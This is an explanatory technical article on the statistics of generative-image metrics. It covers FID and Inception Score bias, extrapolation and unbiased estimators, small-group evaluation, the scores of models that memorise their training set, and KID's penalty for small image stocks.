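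For the formula to be unbiased, this polynomial would have to equal the true FID of the mixture for every $\alpha$. But FID contains the mixture's standard deviation, which is the square root of its variance. If both generators have mean 0, and A has variance 4 and B has variance 1, the mixture has variance $1 + 3\alpha$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1 + 3\alpha}$. No polynomial equals this function over a range of $\alpha$, so no unbiased formula exists.

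The proof relies on mixtures of Gaussians, so it doesn't rule out an unbiased estimator for features that are exactly Gaussian. It also doesn't limit how small the bias can be, since a polynomial of high enough degree can approximate a square root as closely as one likes, even though it can't equal it. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) makes this point in defence of its method, which aims for a negligible bias.

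### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

Chong and Forsyth start from an argument that doesn't require Gaussian features. An FID estimate is a smooth function of sample averages. If one of those averages is off by a small amount $\xi$, the function changes by a term proportional to $\xi$ and a term proportional to $\xi^2$. The term in $\xi$ averages to zero, but the term in $\xi^2$ does not, and its average is proportional to $1/M$. Therefore

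$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_M] \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{M}$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_M$ is the score with $M$ generated images, $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the score with infinitely many, and $K$ depends on the generator.

Plots of FID against $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of images evaluated, are nearly straight lines for several GANs, but the slopes differ greatly between models. These plots can't show that rankings go wrong, because the models produced different kinds of images. A second plot can, because it compares two DCGANs that differ only in being separate training runs. The first network has the better FID at one value of $M$, the two are level at another, and the second network is ahead at a third.

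Their remedy is to find where the line meets $1/M = 0$:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their feature vectors.
2. Choose 15 batch sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. For each batch size, shuffle the images, take that many and compute the FID.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 FIDs as a function of $1/M$, and read off its value at $1/M = 0$.

Chong and Forsyth tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and the predictions were very accurate. This test covers only half the distance of the full extrapolation, since $1/100{,}000$ lies midway between $1/50{,}000$ and 0. They could not measure the FID at infinity directly, so they could only show that repeated estimates of it agreed well with each other.

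Choosing a GAN's inputs from a Sobol sequence instead of at random can also reduce the random scatter in FID estimates. Random inputs leave gaps and clusters, whereas the points in a Sobol sequence fill the space more evenly. For a DCGAN evaluated 50 times with 50,000 images, the Sobol sequence lowered the standard deviation of the FID from 0.058 to 0.044. The average FID hardly changed, from 14.61 to 14.58.

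The Inception Score is also biased, but downwards. Its logarithm is the entropy of the average class prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy is highest when the classes are equally common. In a small batch, some classes appear too often by chance, which makes the average prediction less even and lowers its entropy on average. If every generated image clearly belongs to one of $k$ classes, the logarithm is too low by about $(k-1)/(2M)$ for $M$ images. With 1,000 classes and 5,000 images, a common batch size for this score, the logarithm is about 0.1 too low, which makes the score about 10% too low.

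A small batch therefore makes a generator look worse on both scores. Chong and Forsyth found that the Inception Score is also close to a straight line in $1/M$, so the same extrapolation works. The Inception Score estimates were much noisier, though. BigGAN, trained on ImageNet, scored about 93 with a standard deviation of 2.1 over 50 evaluations.

### How many images an accurate FID needs

Chong and Forsyth did not prove how accurate their extrapolation is for a given number of images. Chen and colleagues supply the missing theory for Gaussian features, a known reference and variances no greater than 1. They show that with $d$ features and $M$ images, the plug-in estimate has a worst-case bias of order $d^2/M$, while its random error is of order $\sqrt{d/M}$ once $M$ exceeds $d$. For feature vectors as long as Inception's, the bias is usually the greater problem. To keep the error constant,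 $M$ must grow in proportion to $d^2$, so doubling the number of features requires four times as many images.

Linear extrapolation removes the part of the bias proportional to $1/M$. This leaves a bias of order $d^3/M^2$, so the number of images needed grows like $d^{3/2}$. Chen and colleagues then add two new methods.

FID-VALE fits a curve instead of a straight line, so it can also remove bias terms proportional to $1/M^2$, $1/M^3$ and so on. It gives more weight to larger batches because their FIDs are less noisy. In tests on ImageNet generators, this weighting reduced the typical error by 17% to 26%, depending on the network that supplied the features.

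FID-RTD avoids squaring errors by multiplying independent estimates. Suppose we want to know $h^2$ but have only noisy estimates of $h$. If we square one estimate, the average result is $h^2$ plus the variance of the noise. If we multiply two estimates from separate groups of images, their errors are independent and the average result is exactly $h^2$. FID-RTD first makes a rough estimate of the covariance matrix from some of the images. It then writes the remaining correction to the FID as a series of products and estimates the factors of each product from separate groups. The series is infinite, so cutting it off leaves a little bias, which shrinks very quickly with each extra term. The number of images needed grows only in proportion to $d$, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

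They checked the theory on artificial Gaussian features with $d = 5{,}000$, $M = 100{,}000$ and a true FID of 5. The average plug-in estimate was 37.9, which is too high by 32.9, close to the 32.7 predicted by the leading term given earlier. The standard deviation was only 0.014, so repeated evaluations would have given almost the same value each time, more than seven times the true FID. Straight-line extrapolation gave −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance. Its smallest batches had 5,000 images, as many as there were features, and at that size the FID is no longer close to linear in $1/M$. Fitting a quadratic gave 6.9, a cubic gave 4.8 and FID-RTD gave 4.9.

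Real images are a harder test because their features aren't Gaussian and nobody knows the true FID. Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images from each of seven ImageNet models. They used 300,000 of each model's images to calculate a reference value with FID-RTD and divided the rest into five blocks of 50,000 for testing. The table gives the average error across the seven models. The last column uses DINOv2 features.

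| Estimator | Order of the bias | Inception, $M = 10{,}000$ | Inception, $M = 50{,}000$ | DINOv2, $M = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | $d^2/M$ | 3.59 | 0.63 | 6.94 |
| Straight-line extrapolation | $d^3/M^2$ | 0.21 | 0.14 | 1.58 |
| FID-VALE with a quadratic | $d^4/M^3$ | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
| FID-RTD | negligible | 101.6 | 0.08 | 1.36 |

Using FID-RTD to calculate the reference value might bias the results in its favour. But FID-RTD also had the lowest error with Inception features and 50,000 images when Chen and colleagues calculated the reference value by straight-line extrapolation. It failed with 10,000 images because it divides them between several stages, and the theory requires each stage to have enough images relative to $d$. Chen and colleagues recommend FID-RTD for 50,000 images, and FID-VALE with a quadratic when fewer are available. Every method took at most two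 seconds to run, far less time than generating the images.

Generating more images removes the bias only slowly. Even with 300,000 images, the plug-in estimate was about 0.12 higher than the FID-RTD value with Inception features, and 1.4 higher with DINOv2 features. The 0.12 gap is as large as some improvements that papers report on CIFAR-10.

These results also help to judge Chong and Forsyth's advice never to compare generators by their FID at a fixed $M$. With Inception features and 50,000 images, the plug-in error averaged 0.63 across the seven models, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Nearly all of the bias was therefore common to all seven and would cancel in a comparison between them. A wrong ranking would be likely only for models whose FIDs differed by about 0.1 or less. With 10,000 images the standard deviation was 0.13, so models with larger gaps could also be misranked.

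The advice matters more when some generators produce much more varied images than others, as in Bińkowski and colleagues' example. The seven ImageNet models all imitate the same photographs, so their covariance matrices must be similar if they do so well. Comparing FIDs computed with different values of $M$ is never safe. For these models, reducing the number of images from 50,000 to 10,000 raises the plug-in score by about 3 points.

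### Small groups

An evaluator can usually generate as many images as needed, but the number of real images may be fixed. This can happen when researchers test whether a generator works equally well for different groups of people. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, with a model that generates chest X-rays for patients of a given age, sex and race. The rarest combinations of these attributes have 47 to 92 real images in the training data.

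Extrapolation helps little with so few images. It assumes that the bias is nearly proportional to $1/M$, which the theory of Chen and colleagues guarantees only when $M$ is larger than some multiple of $d$. With 150 images and 2,048 features, the sample covariance matrix has zero variance in at least 1,899 directions. For a perfect generator with uncorrelated features of variance 1, the measured FID is then roughly $2d - 2\sqrt{dM}$, which is about 2,990 for 150 images and 3,310 for 75. A straight line through these two points, plotted against $1/M$, reaches about 2,660 at $1/M = 0$. The true FID is 0, so extrapolation removes only about 11% of the error at 150 images. The variance of real features is concentrated in fewer directions, so extrapolation should do better on them, but the estimate would still be well above the true value.

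The calculation is the same if the real images are scarce, because FID is symmetric between the two sets. A rare group will therefore tend to have a higher FID than a common one, even if the generator reproduces both equally well. Ibrahim and colleagues encountered a form of this problem with photographs of the back of the eye. They calculated a score that penalises differences in FID between groups, and found that small group sizes dominated the result for combinations of age, sex and race. They consider the scores for each attribute on its own more reliable.

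Comparing several generators on the same group is safer, since all of them are scored against the same real images. Ibrahim and colleagues corrected their FIDs for the estimated bias and checked whether the best generator changed. It stayed the same in 41 of 42 groups, and in 38 of 42 when they replaced FID with KID, which has an unbiased estimator. This is good evidence that the bias didn't change the outcome of most of these comparisons. It doesn't cover the smallest groups, because the check left out four groups with fewer than 120 images.

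### Differences between training runs

A single FID can also mislead because training is partly random. Two networks with the same architecture and training data will differ if they start from different random weights or are trained on the images in a different order. Correcting the bias of each FID or evaluating more images doesn't remove this variation. Measuring it requires training the model several times.

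FID varies little between random batches of images from one trained model. Chong and Forsyth evaluated each of five GANs 50 times with 50,000 images, and the standard deviation of the FID was between 0.04 and 0.06. They also trained 12 DCGANs in the same way and averaged 50 extrapolated FIDs for each. Averaging removes most of the noise between batches, but the 12 networks still had different scores. The scores varied less when the random inputs during training came from a Sobol sequence.

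The variation can be much larger in other settings. Ibrahim and colleagues trained each of their chest X-ray generators three times. CompDiff averaged an FID of 74.7, with a standard deviation of 5.7 between runs. The two rival methods averaged 85.6 and 88.4, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 4.7. With only one run of each, part of the gap could have been luck. Even the average of three CompDiff runs has a standard error of about 3.3 points, or $5.7/\sqrt{3}$.

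The number of training runs also limits what we can conclude from many small comparisons. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues removed the eight rarest combinations of age, sex and race from one version of the training data, and the eight next rarest from another. They trained each method three times on each version, then used each model to generate the eight combinations missing from its training data. CompDiff had the lowest average distance for all 16 combinations, measured with features from a network trained on medical images. These 16 results are not independent, because the same few trained models produced them. When Ibrahim and colleagues treated each trained model as one observation, CompDiff's average advantage over FairDiffusion, the closer rival, was 1.25 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from an advantage of 2.57 to a disadvantage of 0.08, so differences between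 training runs could explain the result.

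## What FID gives a model that copies its training set

A perfect generator's measured FID is above 0 only because the evaluator uses a finite number of its images. A model that memorises its training set can produce only those $N$ images, so the mean and covariance of its features are those of a finite sample, however many images it generates. Its population FID is therefore above 0, and the bias formula from the previous section gives the amount.

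### Why the score equals the bias at N images

Let $f_1, \dots, f_N$ be the feature vectors of the training images. The memorising model produces each image with probability $1/N$, so its exact mean and covariance are

$$\hat\mu_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i, \qquad S_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - \hat\mu_N)(f_i - \hat\mu_N)^\top$$

Its population FID follows from putting these into the usual formula, with $\mu_r$ and $C_r$ for the true distribution of real images:

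$$\mathrm{FID}(p_{\mathrm{emp}}, p_{\mathrm{data}}) = \lVert \hat\mu_N - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(S_N + C_r - 2\,(S_N C_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

The evaluation size $M$ does not appear in this expression.

Now suppose that an evaluator scores a perfect generator with $N$ images, against an exactly known reference. Those images are $N$ independent draws from the true distribution, and so are the training images. The evaluator computes their mean and covariance and puts them into the same formula. The two scores are therefore the same function of the same kind of random sample, so they have the same average:

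$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{FID}(p_{\mathrm{emp}}, p_{\mathrm{data}})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{FID}_N(\text{perfect generator})\big]$$

Since the perfect generator's true FID is 0, the right-hand side is its bias at $N$ images. Most programs divide by $N-1$ when they estimate a covariance, whereas the memorising model's exact covariance has $N$ in the denominator, but this hardly matters even for tiny samples. With one Gaussian feature of variance 1 and ten images, the average FID is 0.155 with either denominator.

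Generating more images helps the perfect generator but not the memorising one. Take 2,048 uncorrelated Gaussian features of variance 1, as before, and let the memorising model store 50,000 images. To leading order, its average measured FID is

$$\frac{d(d+5)}{4}\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

With $M = 50{,}000$, the memorising model scores about 42 and a perfect generator about 21. These scores fall to 23 and 2 with $M = 500{,}000$, and to 21 and 0 with unlimited images. Chong and Forsyth's straight-line extrapolation would also give about 21 for the memorising model, which would be correct because 21 is the distance between the model's distribution and the true one by this measure.

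### Scores for different training sizes

The leading term, $d(d+5)/(4N)$, is accurate only when the errors in the covariance matrix are small, which they aren't when $N is close to $d$ or below it. In this example the squared error of the mean and the total variance of the stored images add up to $d$ on average, so the exact average FID is $2d - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Tr}(S_N^{1/2})$. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large random covariance matrices, closely approximates the trace. The table compares the results for $d = 2{,}048$. Its last column gives the lowest FID that any set of $N$ images could have, as explained below.

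| Stored images $N$ | Leading term | Accurate average | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16,424 | 3,386 | 1,985 |
| 256 | 4,106 | 2,676 | 1,793 |
| 1,024 | 1,026 | 1,397 | 1,025 |
| 2,048 | 513 | 621 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 105.1 | 108.0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 21.0 | 21.1 | 0 |

When $N$ is well above $d$, the leading term is too low by a fraction of about $d/(8N)$, which is 0.5% at 50,000 images and 2.6% at 10,000. It is 17% too low at $N = d$, and too high with a few hundred images or fewer. At 256 images it exceeds 4,096, which is the average score of a model that stores a single image.

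These features vary equally in every direction, so copying appears to raise FID far more than it does with real photographs. For ImageNet generators and Inception features, Chen and colleagues measured an average plug-in error of 3.59 at 10,000 images and 0.63 at 50,000. The generators were good enough that a perfect one should have a similar bias. A model that copies 10,000 random ImageNet photographs should therefore have a population FID of roughly 3.6, and one that copies 50,000 should have roughly 0.6, which is an excellent score for a generator.

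### Fewer images than features

$N$ feature vectors lie in a flat space of at most $N-1$ dimensions, just as two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane. When $N$ is no greater than the feature dimension $d$, the copied images therefore have no variance in at least $d - N + 1$ directions. This gives the FID a lower bound that depends only on $N$ and the real images.

The floor exists because the Fréchet formula gives the smallest average squared distance that the points of one Gaussian must move to turn it into the other. The memorising model's Gaussian lies within the flat space through its $N$ feature vectors. The real Gaussian extends in all directions, so each of its points must move at least the distance to that space. The average squared distance, and so the FID, is therefore at least the variance of the real features in the directions perpendicular to the space.

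This cost is smallest if the flat space runs along the $N-1$ directions in which real images vary most. Write $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots \ge v_d$ for the eigenvalues of $C_r$, which are the variances of the real features along its principal directions. Then, for $N \le d$,

$$\mathrm{FID} \;\ge\; v_N + v_{N+1} + \dots + v_d$$

With 64 images and 2,048 variances of 1, the floor is $2{,}048 - 63 = 1{,}985$. A random set of 64 images scores much worse, about 3,386, because its variance is also wrong in the 63 directions it covers. Its total variance is nearly right but is concentrated in those directions, so each has a variance of about 32 instead of 1. This adds about $(\sqrt{32} - 1)^2 \approx 21.7$ per direction, or nearly 1,370 in total. The error in the mean adds another 32.

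The floor is lower when a few directions hold most of the variance. If the variances are $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots, 1/2{,}048$, the floor with 64 images is 42% of the total variance of real images, compared with 97% when the variances are equal. With 1,024 images it is 8%, compared with 50%. Missing half of the feature directions therefore adds little to a model's FID if real images barely differ in those directions.

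### How 2,049 images could score zero

Once $N$ reaches $d+1$, the floor disappears. In principle, 2,049 feature vectors can match the mean and covariance of all real images exactly.

The construction starts from a regular simplex, the shape with $d+1$ corners that are all the same distance apart. With one feature it is a pair of points, with two an equilateral triangle and with three a regular tetrahedron. We centre the simplex at zero and scale it so that each corner $u_i$ is $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. The corners then have mean zero and, by symmetry, the same variance in every direction. The scaling makes this variance 1, so their covariance is the identity matrix. For two features, the corners can be $(0, \sqrt{2})$, $(\sqrt{1.5}, -\sqrt{0.5})$ and $(-\sqrt{1.5}, -\sqrt{0.5})$. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

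Now stretch and shift the corners:

$$f_i = \mu_r + C_r^{1/2} u_i, \qquad i = 0, \dots, d$$

These points have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $C_r^{1/2} I\, C_r^{1/2} = C_r$. A model that produced images with these feature vectors, equally often, would have a population FID of 0. Bińkowski and colleagues describe FID as a pseudometric, so two different distributions can be at distance zero. This example is extreme because one of the distributions has only 2,049 points. With fewer points, the lowest possible FID would be above zero if the real features vary in all 2,048 directions.

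There may be no images with these feature vectors. Inception's features are never negative, but the construction can require negative values, and even a vector with only positive values might not match any photograph. The example therefore doesn't show how easily a generator could achieve such a score, but it does show that FID has no term for the number of different images. In the uncorrelated example, 2,049 random images average about 620, 50,000 random images average 21, and 2,049 images placed by the construction score 0. More random images improve the score only because their mean and covariance tend to be closer to the true values. FID also has no term for whether the images are new.

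### Copying against a GAN

Gulrajani and colleagues compared copying with a real generator on CIFAR-10. The generator was a WGAN-GP, a type of GAN with a more stable training method. They scored its images and the training set itself by the same metrics:

| Score | GAN | Copied training set |
|---|---|---|
| FID against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |

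The memorising model easily scores best on all three. When the training images are also the reference set, its population FID is 0 because the two distributions are identical. The remaining 0.51 presumably comes from sampling.

The FID of 5.63 is the distance between CIFAR-10's training and test images. For the same comparison, Bińkowski and colleagues found about 8.1 with 10,000 images on each side. If each set of 10,000 contributed about half of that, the small test set would account for about 4 of the 5.63 points, and copying the 50,000 training photographs would add only about 1.6. This split is rough, since the two papers may have computed the features slightly differently.

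In a second experiment, Gulrajani and colleagues measured how many training images a model must copy to beat a GAN. They trained a WGAN-GP on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then scored random subsets of the training set. A subset of 1,024 images was enough to beat the GAN on FID, and 32 images were enough on the Inception Score. They expected the GAN's images to be less realistic than photographs, but expected it to produce at least 100,000 or so that a person could tell apart.

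A stock of 1,024 images is smaller than the number of features, so the copied images had no variance in at least 1,025 of the 2,048 directions. Their mean and covariance were still closer to the real ones than the GAN's were. The missing directions must therefore matter little with real Inception features, and the GAN's lack of realism must have raised its FID more than the small stock raised the copier's.

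These results partly reflect how weak GANs were at the time. Stein and colleagues list an FID of 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 model, which is far better than 38.6 but still worse than the 0.51 for copying, and published CIFAR-10 scores normally use the training images as the reference. Gulrajani and colleagues see a deeper problem with FID as a benchmark, because it is unclear what a model would gain by generalising if the training set already gets close to the best possible score, even against test images.

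### Held-out photographs as a baseline

A generator's FID is easier to interpret beside the FID of real photographs that were not used for training. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) measured this for ImageNet by comparing 50,000 real validation images with the mean and covariance of the training set. It scored 50,000 images from each generator in the same way. The real photographs had an FID of 1.68, and several generators had lower (better) scores.

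The best ones were trained directly on FID. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned existing generators to reduce the Fréchet distance, estimating the feature means and covariances from running averages instead of a single small batch. During fine-tuning, the only information about real images came from one mean and one covariance matrix for each feature network.

The table shows some of the results. FDr⁶ is the average of six ratios, one for each of six networks, including Inception and DINOv2. Each ratio is the generator's Fréchet distance under that network divided by the validation images' distance. Real validation images therefore score exactly 1, and lower is better.

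| Images scored | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| BAR-L, the best generator not fine-tuned in this way | 1.01 | 3.57 |
| pMF-H, before fine-tuning | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H, fine-tuned on Inception features | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H, fine-tuned on features from three networks | 0.77 | 1.89 |

Scores from other papers are similar. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a best FID of 0.97 without a Fréchet loss and 0.72 with one. These figures come from the original publications, so the comparison with 1.68 is less exact.

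An FID below 1.68 does not mean that a generator's images are more realistic than photographs. When Yang and colleagues asked people to choose between generated and real images, people preferred the real photographs more often, even against the most successful generator, the version of pMF-H with an FID of 0.77. Fine-tuning a smaller version of pMF on features from the SigLIP network also produced better-formed objects than fine-tuning it on Inception features, despite a much worse FID (7.71 compared with 0.81).

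By the identity above, the validation score of 1.68 is also the FID, with unlimited generated images, of a model that only repeats the 50,000 validation photographs. The best generators score better, at 0.72, but they trained on about 1.28 million images. A model that copied all of those would match the reference set exactly. Its only error would be the sampling bias at $M = 50{,}000$, which is about 0.6 according to Chen and colleagues' measurements, so it would probably score slightly better than the best generators.

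The same figure suggests that sampling accounts for less than half of the 1.68. The rest presumably comes from small differences between ImageNet's training and validation photographs. If the sampling bias of the fine-tuned generators is also about 0.6, their population FID against the training set is only about 0.1, so they have very little room to improve.

Each dataset needs its own baseline. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) reports an FID of 2.31 between samples of 10,000 real chest X-rays, with a standard deviation of 0.016 over 20 resamples. The comparable figure for CIFAR-10 is about 8.1. With the same numbers of images and features, the X-ray figure is lower because Inception features vary less across X-rays than across photographs of animals and vehicles. Each of the two samples contributes half of the FID, so a model that copied 10,000 images would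 have a population FID of about 1.2 for the X-rays and about 4 for CIFAR-10. A score of 3 would therefore be worse than copying for the X-rays but better than copying for CIFAR-10.

### Few images evaluated or few images stored

The bias from evaluating with few images is easy to confuse with the penalty for a model that draws on a small stock of images, since both come from the same formula. Zhang and colleagues confuse the two when explaining why FID is high for diffusion models that memorise small training sets. They trained models on $N$ images, with $N$ between 64 and 65,536, and evaluated each model with 50,000 generated images. They write that FID is large when $N$ is small because it is biased towards the diversity of the evaluated images, and they cite Chong and Forsyth as having proved this.

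Low diversity does cause a memorising model's high FID, but Chong and Forsyth's result concerns the $K/M$ term, the gap between measured and population FID, which vanishes as $M$ grows. Their paper has no result about memorising models or training size. A memorising model's high FID is mostly its population value, which remains however large $M$ is.

In the uncorrelated example, a model that copies 64 images has a population FID of about 3,386. Scoring it with 50,000 images adds only about 0.1, because each stored image appears almost 800 times and the batch matches the model's distribution almost exactly. A perfect generator scored with the same number of images has a bias of 21. The sampling bias is therefore roughly 200 times smaller for the memorising model, even though its FID is 160 times larger.

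The two effects can work in opposite directions. A small $M$ tends to favour generators with little variety, as in the 2,048-feature example of Bińkowski and colleagues, whereas a small $N$ worsens a generator's score because the generator's covariance really is wrong.

| | Few images evaluated (small $M$) | Few images stored (small $N$) |
|---|---|---|
| Population FID | unchanged | higher |
| Generating more images | removes the error | makes almost no difference |
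| Extrapolating to infinite $M$ | removes most of the error | leaves the penalty in place |
| Generators with little variety | score too well compared with varied ones | score badly |

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a generator to lower its Fréchet distance. When they computed the distance from single batches of 1,024 images, the generator's FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. When they computed it from a running store of 50,000 recent images, FID fell to 0.89. They attribute the failure to unstable estimates from small batches. The preference for less varied generators at small $M$ could also have contributed, since a generator can lower the FID of a small batch partly by producing less varied images.

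An evaluator can check whether a small sample is inflating a model's FID by scoring the model again with more images. If the FID is 40 with 10,000 images and hardly changes with 100,000, sample size doesn't explain the score. But FID alone can't be used to distinguish a model that repeats a few good photographs from one that makes many new but unrealistic images.

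## Why KID is unbiased yet still penalises a small set of images

FID has no unbiased estimator because its formula contains a matrix square root. KID's formula contains only averages of similarities, which can be estimated without bias from a sample of any size. KID's population value still depends on how many different images a generator can produce, though much less than FID's does.

### Leaving out each image's comparison with itself

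KID adds the average similarity of two generated images to that of two real images, then subtracts twice the average similarity of a generated image and a real one. KID computes the first average over the $M(M-1)$ ordered pairs of different images in a batch of $M$ generated images. The two images in each pair are independent draws from the generator, so their similarity $K(g_i, g_j)$ has the expected value $\mathbb{E}\,K(g, g')$. The average has the same expected value for any $M$ of 2 or more. The other two averages are unbiased for the same reason.

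Including each image's comparison with itself would spoil this. Self-comparisons would make up $M$ of the $M^2$ pairs, and an image is on average more similar to itself than to another image. The estimate would then be too high on average by

$$\frac{1}{M}\Big[\mathbb{E}\,K(g, g) - \mathbb{E}\,K(g, g')\Big]$$

plus a similar amount for the real images, with $R$ in place of $M$.

Suppose real images have one feature, which is −1 or 1 equally often. KID's kernel, $(xy + 1)^3$, is 8 for two images that match and 0 for two that differ, so it averages 4 for independent images. If we score two images from a perfect generator against an exactly known reference, the estimate is $K(g_1, g_2) + 4 - 2 \cdot 4$, which is 4 if the two images match and −4 if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages 0, the correct value for a perfect generator. If we also compared each generated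 image with itself, the estimates would be 4 and 0, and the average would be 2.

A squared distance can't be −4, but an estimate of one can. When the true value is 0, unbiased estimates must average 0, so if they vary at all, some must be negative. *M3-Score* (2026), a set of scores for generated radiology images, replaces negative estimates with zero. In the two-image example, this would raise the average from 0 to 2. With realistic batches, the estimates vary much less, so replacing the negative ones adds only a small bias.

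### KID between real photographs

Bińkowski and colleagues also calculated KID between CIFAR-10's training and test images. It was essentially always 0 with only 2,000 images, whereas FID was still well above 0 with 10,000. Their results for trained GANs also include real test images as a baseline:

| Dataset | Real images, FID | Real images, KID | Best GAN, FID | Best GAN, KID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
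| Bedrooms (LSUN) | 2.49 | 0.000 | 31.95 | 0.028 |
| Celebrity faces | 2.25 | 0.000 | 20.55 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.11 | 0.000 | 37.52 | 0.026 |

Rounding doesn't explain the zeros. For the best bedroom GAN, one FID point corresponds to a KID of about 0.0009. If the real bedrooms' FID of 2.49 reflected an actual difference of the same kind, their KID would be about 0.002, which would show at three decimal places. So most of the 2.49 is probably bias.

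The results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are less clear. One GAN had an FID of 3.39, better than the 4.31 for real test images. The real images had a better KID, at 0.003 compared with 0.006, but the standard deviations were 0.003 and 0.005, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Variance and averaging over subsets

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in any one evaluation. Sutherland and Deka (2019), in *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators*, give the exact variance for a nearly identical estimator with $m$ generated and $m$ real images:

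$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{2\,\zeta_2 + 4(m-2)\,\zeta_1}{m(m-1)}$$

To define $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$, we match each generated image with a real one. For any two pairs, let $h$ be the similarity of the two generated images plus the similarity of the two real images, minus the two similarities between a generated image from one pair and a real image from the other. The estimate is the average of $h$. The variance of $h$ over randomly chosen pairs is $\zeta_2$, and $\zeta_1$ is the variance that remains after we average $h$ over one of the two pairs.

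If the generator is perfect, that average is 0 whichever pair we fix, so $\zeta_1 = 0$ and the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. For an imperfect generator, it usually shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The bedroom results fit this pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.000 for real images, 0.002 for the GAN with a KID of 0.028, and 0.003 for the worst GAN, whose KID was 0.370.

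Sutherland and Deka note that the estimator has nearly the lowest variance possible without bias, so reducing the variance further mostly requires more images. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of images. Bińkowski and colleagues therefore calculated KID on 1,000 images at a time and averaged the results of 100 repetitions. This average is unbiased because each estimate is unbiased. Averaging FID in the same way would not remove the large bias of an FID computed from 1,000 images.

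The 100 subsets come from the same 25,000 generated images, so they overlap and their errors are not independent. If the standard deviation between subsets is 0.002, dividing by $\sqrt{100}$ would give an uncertainty of 0.0002 for the average. But the full batch is only 25 times as large as a subset, so its uncertainty is about $0.002/\sqrt{25} = 0.0004$, and drawing more subsets cannot reduce it further.

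### Copies bring the self-comparisons back

A memorising model can produce the same image more than once in a batch. The condition $i \neq j$ excludes comparing a generated image with itself, but not with another copy of the same image.

Write $A = \mathbb{E}\,K(x, x)$ for the average similarity of a real image to itself and $B = \mathbb{E}\,K(x, x')$ for that of two independent real images. Two images from the memorising model are copies of the same training image with probability $1/N$. Averaged over random training sets, their expected similarity is therefore $A/N + (1 - 1/N)B$. Two reference images have expected similarity $B$, and so do a generated image and a reference image, provided the reference images are held out. This gives

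$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KID}] = \frac{A}{N} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)B + B - 2B = \frac{A - B}{N}$$

The evaluation size $M$ does not appear, so generating more images does not change the expected score.

In the example with one feature, $A = 8$ and $B = 4$. Suppose the model stores two random images. Half the time they match, so the model always produces the same value and its KID is $8 + 4 - 2 \cdot 4 = 4$. The rest of the time they differ, so the model's distribution is exactly right and its KID is 0. The average is 2, which matches the formula. A perfect generator evaluated with two images also scores 2 on average if self-comparisons are included. Similarly, a memorising model's population FID equals, on average, the bias of a perfect generator's plug-in estimate at $N$ images.

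The penalty is exactly proportional to $1/N$ because KID is a squared distance between two averages. Muandet, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2014) define the kernel mean of a distribution as the average of the functions $K(x, \cdot)$ over all its images, and estimate it with the average over a sample. The memorising model's kernel mean is a sample average over $N$ images, and the expected squared error of an average of $N$ independent quantities is their variance divided by $N$.

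The sign of the expected score changes if the reference set is the training set. A generated image has a $1/N$ chance of being a copy of the reference image it is compared with, which raises the expected similarity between the two to $A/N + (1 - 1/N)B$. The usual estimator still leaves out self-comparisons among the reference images, so the expected score becomes $-(A - B)/N$, which is lower, and so better, when the copied training set is smaller.

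### How the penalty compares with FID's

The earlier FID examples used 2,048 uncorrelated Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1. With the same features, $x^\top x/d$ is close to 1 for an image compared with itself, so the kernel is about $(1 + 1)^3 = 8$. For two independent images, $x^\top x'/d$ is close to 0 and the kernel is about 1. The penalty is therefore about $7/N$, or exactly $(7 + 9/d + 8/d^2)/N$.

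FID's penalty in this example is about $d^2/(4N)$, or roughly a million divided by $N$. It is large because FID adds up the squared errors of about $d^2$ covariance entries. KID divides each product of two features by $d$, so those squared errors shrink by a factor of $d^2$.

KID scores are generally smaller than FID scores, so we need a common reference to compare them. We can use a generator that makes new images whose features have the right spread, but whose average for each feature is off by 0.1 standard deviations. Its FID is $2{,}048 \times 0.1^2 \approx 20.5$ and its KID is about $(1 + 0.1^2)^3 - 1 \approx 0.030$.

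| Generator | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of 64 images | 3,386 | 0.109 |
| Copies of 256 images | 2,676 | 0.027 |
| Copies of 1,024 images | 1,397 | 0.0068 |
| Copies of 10,000 images | 108 | 0.0007 |
| Copies of 50,000 images | 21.1 | 0.00014 |
| New images, means off by 0.1 | 20.5 | 0.030 |

By FID, the generator of new images is about as good as copying 50,000 images. By KID, it is slightly worse than copying 256.

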